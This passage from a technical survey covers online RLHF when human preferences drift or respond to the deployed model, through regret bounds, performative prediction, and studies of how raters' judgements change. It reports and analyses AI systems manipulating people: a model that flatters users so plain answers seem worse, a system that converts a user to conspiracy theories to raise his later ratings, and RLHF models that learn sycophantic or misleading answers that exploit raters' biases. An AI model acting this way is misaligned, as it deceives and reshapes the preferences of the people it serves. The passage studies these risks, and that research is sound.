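The earlier adaptation of the proof by Wang and colleagues, which gave a linear regret bound for a greedy learner that pools all its ratings, suggests what is possible. Suppose the learner instead discards its data every Δ rounds and starts again. Let V now be the sum of the largest changes in any answer's reward, with rewards between 0 and 1. Within a block, the reward can move by at most 1 and by at most that block's share of V. The squared movements therefore add up to at most V over all the blocks. Applying the earlier bound to each block gives total dynamic regret of order

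(1/β) · e^(2/β) · [ (T/Δ) · log T · log(NT/δ) + V · Δ ].

The best Δ is of order √(T/V), up to logarithms, and the regret then grows like √(VT). Forgetting restores a sublinear rate when V is fixed, but the constants are prohibitively large. With β = 1, V = 10, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound takes about 600 billion rounds to fall below T/8, the reference policy's maximum regret.

### When each update moves the judges

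A limit on the total change in preferences is plausible when the change comes from outside causes, such as a news event or a new group of raters. It is much less plausible when the model itself changes people's preferences, because every update can add to the total.

Suppose each update changes some win probability by 0.01. This can go on indefinitely, for example if people tire of whatever style they see most and their taste swings back and forth. V is then 0.01·T, and for ten options Saha and Gupta's bound becomes (0.01 · 10)^(1/3) · T, or 0.46·T. The worst possible learner loses 0.5·T, so the bound is almost uninformative even without its logarithmic factors. The bound based on the number of switches, S, is no better, since S = T makes it √K · T. The √(VT) rate also becomes proportional to T. The bounds remain useful only if the changes shrink as the policy settles, which is the hope behind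 performative stability.

Low dynamic regret can also hide a bad outcome. Suppose users rate plain and flattering answers from 0 to 1, and their ratings depend on the style they received in the previous round:

| Style in the previous round | Rating of a plain answer | Rating of a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Dynamic regret takes users' current tastes as given, including tastes the model has created, so it can be zero even when a different model would earn more. Suppose a model always flatters and earns 0.5 per round. Its users have become used to flattery and would rate a plain answer only 0.4, so flattery is the best choice in every round and dynamic regret is zero. A model that always gave plain answers would earn 0.9 per round.

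### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define a measure that includes this loss. In their setting, the loss in round t can depend on every action so far, x₁ to x_t. The policy regret of a learner that plays X₁, X₂ and so on is

E[ sum of f_t(X₁, …, X_t) ] − min over y of [ sum of f_t(y, …, y) ].

The second term is the loss the learner would have had if it had played y from the beginning and the world had reacted to y. Ordinary regret replaces only the current action and keeps the learner's actual past, so its benchmark is f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y). Arora and colleagues object that this benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the world reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner plays another. A learner can achieve low ordinary regret by making all the alternatives look bad. The flattering model in the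 example does this, but its policy regret is about 0.4·T.

Policy regret is much harder to control. Arora and colleagues prove that for every learner there is an environment in which policy regret grows linearly with T. In their example, the learner plays some action y in the first round with probability p. If it does, every later loss is 1, whatever it plays; otherwise, every later loss is 0. The learner's expected loss is about pT, but constantly playing another action would have incurred no loss. With ten actions, some action has p of at least 0.1, so policy regret can reach about 100,000 over a million rounds. Ordinary regret is zero, because no later action would have helped. This corresponds to a first deployment that permanently changes how people judge, in a way the learner could not have known beforehand.

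A positive result holds if the environment forgets. Suppose each loss depends only on the current action and the previous m. Arora and colleagues take any bandit algorithm with sublinear regret and make it repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The algorithm receives only the average loss of the batch. At most m rounds per batch still reflect earlier actions, and the rest show how the environment responds to the current action once it has adjusted. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, policy regret is at most

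τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the error from the lingering effects of earlier actions but leave fewer opportunities to learn. For EXP3 with k actions, the best batch length gives a bound with leading term (m + 1) · (7k log k)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With ten actions, a memory of one round and a million rounds, the batches last about 18 rounds and the bound is about 109,000, compared with a maximum possible loss of one million. Over only 650 rounds, the number that Xiong and colleagues' online guarantee requires for 100 features, the same formula gives 816, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 650.

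For online RLHF, this suggests keeping each model in use until people have adjusted to it and giving less weight to the judgements they make just after an update. Arora and colleagues show that when m is known, the learner can ignore the first m losses of each batch, which improves the bound's dependence on m. They also extend the method to benchmarks that may switch actions up to s times, so it can handle both outside drift and the learner's own influence. With s = 10 in the same example, the leading term rises to about 450,000. Competing with every possible sequence of actions is harder still. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) shows that learners can't always do this efficiently, even when the environment has a bounded memory and satisfies a further restriction.

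These theorems assume numerical losses, and comparisons create an additional problem. Under Bradley-Terry, users accustomed to plain answers in the example would prefer them 57% of the time, while users accustomed to flattery would prefer flattery 52% of the time. Raising both ratings in the lower row by 0.5, to 0.9 and 1.0, would leave these percentages unchanged but make always flattering the better policy, with a rating of 1.0 against 0.9. Comparisons made within each group can't distinguish these two cases, however many the learner collects. The learner would need ratings on a common scale, or judgements from people who have spent time using both models.

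## Preferences that respond to the deployed model

Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the data that later models learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), the name comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" performs an apology instead of describing one.

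Online RLHF has the same structure if people come to like, or tire of, the style of the model they use. The deployed model, which is part of the training loop, then causes the change in their judgement, so we can ask whether repeated refitting converges and whether it converges to a good model.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues replace the usual fixed data distribution with a map D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it induces itself:

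PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the distribution it induces, so refitting on data from that distribution returns the same model.

In one of their examples, forecasts of a coin flip influence the coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25. When X = 1, it forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. When X = 1, it forecasts 83% although the true probability is 77%, but its squared loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. A language model could similarly score well by changing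 people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can deploy one model, refit it on the resulting data and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how well every other model would do on the data produced by deploying it.

### When repeated refitting converges

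The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three quantities. The sensitivity s limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness L limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. The curvature c is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. (In their notation these are ε, β and γ, but here β remains the strength of the KL penalty.)

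One refit multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

sL/c.

If two deployed models are a distance D apart, their data distributions differ by at most sD, which changes the gradient of the loss by at most sLD. If the loss has curvature of at least c, its minimum moves by at most sLD/c. When sL/c is below 1, repeated refitting therefore converges to a single stable model. At sL/c = ½, ten rounds reduce the distance to that model by a factor of at least 1,000.

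Refitting can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 otherwise. A learner that refits to the latest outcome alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and no stable model exists.

Retraining can converge to a stable model that is far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when s/c is small. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, calculate how much worse the stable model is when the model predicts a single number. If predicting θ shifts the number's mean by μθ and its spread by σθ, the stable model's excess loss is σ²/(1 − μ)² times the lowest possible loss. With μ = σ = 0.5, the stable model has twice the loss of the optimal one.

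Sample size is a further obstacle. The finite-sample theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires a number of samples per round that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, whereas the requirement in Xiong and colleagues' guarantee for fixed preferences grows only polynomially with the number of features. Kabra and Patel show that even for a simple shift in the mean, using a constant number of samples per round leaves a permanent error, which can be removed by using growing batches or increasing regularisation.

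### Four rounds with a frozen judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) connect this theory to RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. In each round, they used a seven-billion-parameter gold judge to compare answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, and trained the policy against that reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is a widely used method that improves a policy through many small gradient steps.

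The experiments used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration. The fitted reward moved closer to the gold judge's reward each round, but the gains shrank after the third. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size, as we would expect, since the judge was frozen and old labels stayed correct. Restarting each round from the initial policy was the most reliable choice, because policies that had exploited errors in an early reward model often failed to recover. Every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

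In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues argue that iterated RLHF is a case of performative prediction, because the reward model determines the policy, whose answers become data for the next reward model. They also argue that the convergence theorem for performative prediction generally doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO produces. Their experiments do not measure this sensitivity.

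Their map from reward models to data captures only answer shift, since the gold judge's verdict on a given pair never changes. If the class of reward models contains the judge's true reward and the data cover the relevant answers, unlimited labels identify that reward in every round. That reward is then a stable point, however erratically PPO behaves. Instability arises only when the reward class can't represent the judge, as in the earlier three-answer cycle.

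### How far a small change in reward moves the policy

For the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem, the claim about sensitivity is too strong, because the Gibbs policy changes smoothly with the reward. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, bounds how fast a policy can change when the objective includes an entropy bonus of weight β, which rewards randomness. In a one-step problem, changing every reward by at most Δ moves at most

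Δ/(2β)

of the policy's probability from some answers to others. The bound carries over to a KL penalty, because the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a fixed term, β log reference(a|x), in the reward. At β = 0.1, a reward change of 0.01 moves at most 5% of the probability.

Wolf and colleagues, however, used a β of 0.0001. At that value, a change of only 0.001 in the reward difference between two equally likely answers moves the exact Gibbs policy's probability of choosing one of them from 50% to 99.995%. Their policy could therefore have been highly sensitive to the reward even with a perfect optimiser. PPO also has no comparable guarantee of smoothness, because it stops after a limited number of steps and its result depends on the starting policy and on chance.

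The theorem's other conditions are also doubtful for a neural reward model. The model's loss isn't convex in the network's parameters, and the logistic loss becomes almost flat when one answer nearly always wins. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework in terms of a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits RLHF better because the judges react to a model's answers, not its weights.

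Xu's bound gives a simple convergence condition when judges' preferences respond to the deployed policy. Suppose moving a fraction v of that policy's probability changes each answer's reward by at most s·v, for suitably chosen offsets. If the learner has enough new labels to recover the current reward, its next Gibbs policy moves by at most s·v/(2β). Refitting therefore converges whenever s is below 2β.

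### Two answers and a responsive judge

A small example shows what happens on either side of this threshold. There is one prompt with two answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each with probability ½. Let p be the probability of A under the deployed model, and suppose that the reward difference between A and B is

κ(p − ½).

With a positive κ, people come to prefer the answer they see more often, and with a negative κ they grow tired of it. (This κ has nothing to do with the constant of Li and colleagues.) A learner that refits to the latest round, with unlimited labels, deploys

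p′ = σ(κ(p − ½)/β)

in the next round. The logistic curve has a slope of at most ¼, so one round multiplies the distance between any two values of p by at most |κ|/(4β). If |κ| is below 4β, which is 0.4 at β = 0.1, refitting converges to an even split.

The table shows the probability of A at β = 0.1, starting from a model that gives A 51% of the time. It compares refitting to the latest round with pooling the labels from all rounds. If the second answer in each pair comes from the reference policy, half of all pairs compare A with B whatever p is, so pooling gives every round equal weight.

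| Round | κ = 0.3, latest | κ = 1, latest | κ = 1, pooled | κ = −1, latest | κ = −1, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 50.7% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 56.2% | 54.4% | 56.2% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 65.1% | 56.5% | 34.9% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 81.8% | 58.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 50.2% | 96.0% | 61.4% | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 50.2% | 99.0% | 64.1% | 99.0% | 50.0% |
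| 8 | 50.1% | 99.3% | 66.7% | 0.7% | 50.0% |

With κ = 1, the loop settles at 99.3%. If it had started at 49%, it would have settled at 0.7%. Sampling error can determine which of the two it reaches, because even after 40,000 comparisons of A with B, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of 0.01, and an error of that size moves the next policy by 2.5 percentage points. With κ = −1, the learner always responds to preferences that its previous model created, and it ends up alternating between 99.3% and 0.7%.

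Pooling stops the alternation because each new round has less influence on the average. It doesn't prevent lock-in. An unchanging policy produces the same labels in every round, so pooling doesn't change which policies are stable. With κ = 1, it only slows the approach to a stable policy, and A's share is still about 89% in round 20. Pooling helps against overshooting but also delays the response to outside changes.

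Other work also finds that the value of old data depends on how the world responds. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) finds that reusing data from several deployments reduces the samples needed per round when the environment depends strongly on its own previous state. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If each new training set is 10% real text, the first model's influence halves about every seven rounds. If developers instead keep all old data and each addition is 10% real text, the total number of rounds must eventually grow about 1,000-fold for each halving.

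Hardt's main result concerns outcomes that depend partly on the model and partly on something it can't affect, such as an item's quality. He proves that suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of this stable signal even when the model's influence is much stronger. Regularisation here controls feedback, whereas its usual purpose is to prevent overfitting.

The KL penalty can do the same in the two-answer example. Suppose κ = 1 and A is inherently better than B by 0.1, so the reward difference is 0.1 + κ(p − ½). At β = 0.1, a loop that starts with A's probability below about a third ends with it at only 2%, because familiarity with B outweighs the difference in quality. At β = 0.3, every starting point leads to a policy that gives A 78% of the time. The stronger penalty prevents lock-in on B, but the policy still gives B 22% of the time. His guarantee covers only the direction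 of the final preference, and its size still depends on the feedback.

### Why comparisons can't identify the best policy

Refitting needs only reward differences, so comparisons are enough to find a stable policy. They aren't enough to find an optimal one. If deploying π produces the reward r_π, the value of π is

J(π) = E_π[r_π(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ reference).

Comparisons collected while π is deployed determine the reward r_π only up to an offset c_π(x) for each prompt x. When the reward is fixed, every policy has the same offset, which cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's. When each policy induces its own reward, the difference in value includes the average of c_π(x) − c_π′(x) over prompts, which the comparisons cannot determine.

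Take the two-answer example with κ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, where refitting converges to an even split. Suppose first that the average of the two rewards is 0 under every policy. The value of a policy is then

0.3 · (p − ½)² − 0.1 · KL(policy ‖ reference).

This is 0 for the even split and positive for every other policy, so the loop converges to the worst policy. The best policies give one answer 93% of the time and have a value of 0.0115. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that even when refitting converges, the performative risk can be concave, with its lowest values at the ends of the range.

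Now suppose that both rewards fall by 0.02 when the model gives A 93% of the time, perhaps because people find the model repetitive. The even split is then better than the 93% policy. Judges who are used to the 93% policy still prefer A to B 53% of the time, so their comparisons cannot reveal the drop in rewards, however many are collected.

The earlier example of plain and flattering answers has the same problem, and low policy regret requires the same missing information. In ordinary performative prediction, a developer can calculate the loss of any model by deploying it and observing the outcomes. Miller and colleagues' algorithms for lowering the performative risk rely on this. An RLHF developer who collects only comparisons cannot measure the loss this way. Even ratings can mislead, since a person who has become stricter may give the same answer a lower score without being any worse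 off.

### Performative reinforcement learning

A deployed model may also change the situations it later encounters. For instance, users who learn that a chatbot gives short answers may start asking simpler questions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) allows both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states to depend on the deployed policy.

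Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, action a has reward ½ − εθ and action b has reward ½ + εθ. Whenever θ is positive, b has the higher reward, so the only stable policy always takes b and averages ½ per step. A policy that takes action a 25% of the time averages ½ + ε/8 per step, which is 0.525 when ε = 0.2. Occasionally taking the worse action raises the reward of the better one, but a learner that treats the current rewards as fixed does not account for this effect.

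Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated optimisation converges to a stable policy when a quadratic regulariser is strong enough. Its weight must exceed

12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and transitions that don't respond at all, the weight must be about 7.6 million times ε_r. Even a sensitivity of 0.001 requires a weight of about 7,600, which would overwhelm rewards between 0 and 1. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the convergence result to problems with infinitely many states, where the bound depends on the number of features instead.

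Both results concern stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives a method for finding the optimal one. In its simulation, each action's reward equals the probability that the policy takes it, which with two actions is the earlier example with κ = 2. Repeated retraining never left the uniform policy, which is stable, while the paper's method did better. The method requires the amount of reward each deployed policy earns, which can't be determined from comparisons alone.

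### Which of a person's preferences should count

Even complete knowledge of how people respond to a model would not settle which of their preferences to judge it by, which is a question about values. If a model changes what someone wants, it may do well by their old preferences and badly by their new ones, or the reverse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a decision process in which the person's reward function can also change.

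In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. At first he dislikes this and rates it −100. Once he believes them, he rates further exposure +100, while doing nothing earns 0. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans for more than two steps. Bob would object to this before the change but approve of it afterwards. They call such a case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best according to all the reward functions Bob could have.

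They compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to influence |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Locks in early views |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Rules out help to improve on that course |
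| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter their course | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, with no planning ahead | Still permits clickbait, and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to hold | Often allows only inaction |

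The paper proposes ParetoUD, which accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. From those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets the first condition is inaction.

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and to the myopic objective, because training doesn't plan beyond that answer. In an online loop, whose preferences count also depends on how the data is handled. A learner refitted only to the latest labels reflects people's current preferences. Pooling all rounds weights past and present preferences by their number of labels. A frozen judge keeps the preferences it learned in training, which resembles the initial-reward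 objective.

Refitting more often doesn't solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues note that a person whose preferences are locked in may express them again when asked. This happens in the two-answer loop with κ = 1. At 99.3%, new labels confirm the existing policy, but the judges would have confirmed the opposite policy just as firmly if the loop had gone the other way.

### Do people's judgements actually respond?

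The best experimental evidence in this area is about how researchers ask for judgements. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short vehicle routes on a grid. They first taught everyone the same scoring rules, so the underlying reward was the same for all. They then tried to influence people to judge a route either by the points it had collected or by how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones.

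In the first experiment, with 124 participants, the screen showed some people the points and others the shortfall. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their judgments moved significantly towards the criterion they saw. Training people to apply one of the criteria also had a significant effect, with ten participants in each condition. When people trained on one game then judged a different one, only training on points still had an effect, perhaps because the harder calculation of shortfalls had tired the others. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings.

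These experiments show that win probabilities can change while the reward stays the same. They are weak evidence for a performative effect in chatbots, because the researchers influenced people deliberately, in an artificial task, and no deployed model was involved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies by Treiman and colleagues, in which people changed their labels when they believed the labels would train a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. These studies are closer to RLHF, but people were responding to the purpose of their labels, which could stay the same in every round. The fixed-preference theorems still hold under a constant bias of this kind, though the bias changes what the learner learns.

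Studies of misled raters involve trained language models more directly. Xu discusses work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which RLHF moved models from truthful answers towards persuasive but misleading ones that exploited raters' biases. Carroll and colleagues similarly interpret research on sycophancy and deception as showing that a model can win comparisons by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or omitting inconvenient information. This can happen without any change in the raters' preferences. If a rater would always have fallen for a misleading answer, its win probability is fixed, and training has only made the model more likely to produce it. This is answer shift with a mistaken judge, so the fixed-preference theorems still apply.

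It is therefore important to distinguish three explanations for a change in the labels:

| Explanation | Verdicts on old pairs | A test |
|---|---|---|
| People's values have changed | Change | The new verdict persists when they know the facts and under the original instructions |
| People apply different standards | Can change | The old verdict returns under the original instructions and interface |
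| New answers deceive people | Need not change | The verdict on new pairs reverses when they learn the facts |

The explanations can overlap, since repeated deception may change what people believe and so how they judge old answers. Their remedies differ. Better instructions or a stable interface can correct a change in standards, and fact-checking or more time can help deceived raters. If values have changed, the developer faces the choice that Carroll and colleagues describe.

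None of these studies measures κ, the strength with which judgements respond to a deployed model. Even a small effect could matter. At β = 0.1, lock-in becomes possible once κ exceeds 0.4. At that threshold, users of a model that always gives B would choose A 45% of the time, and users of a model that always gives A would choose A 55% of the time. At β = 0.04, the corresponding rates are 48% and 52%.

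If the judgements are independent, researchers would need about 400 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference at the 5% significance level, and about 2,500 per group for the smaller one. They would have to assign the models at random, because people who choose a chatty model may have preferred chatty answers before using it.
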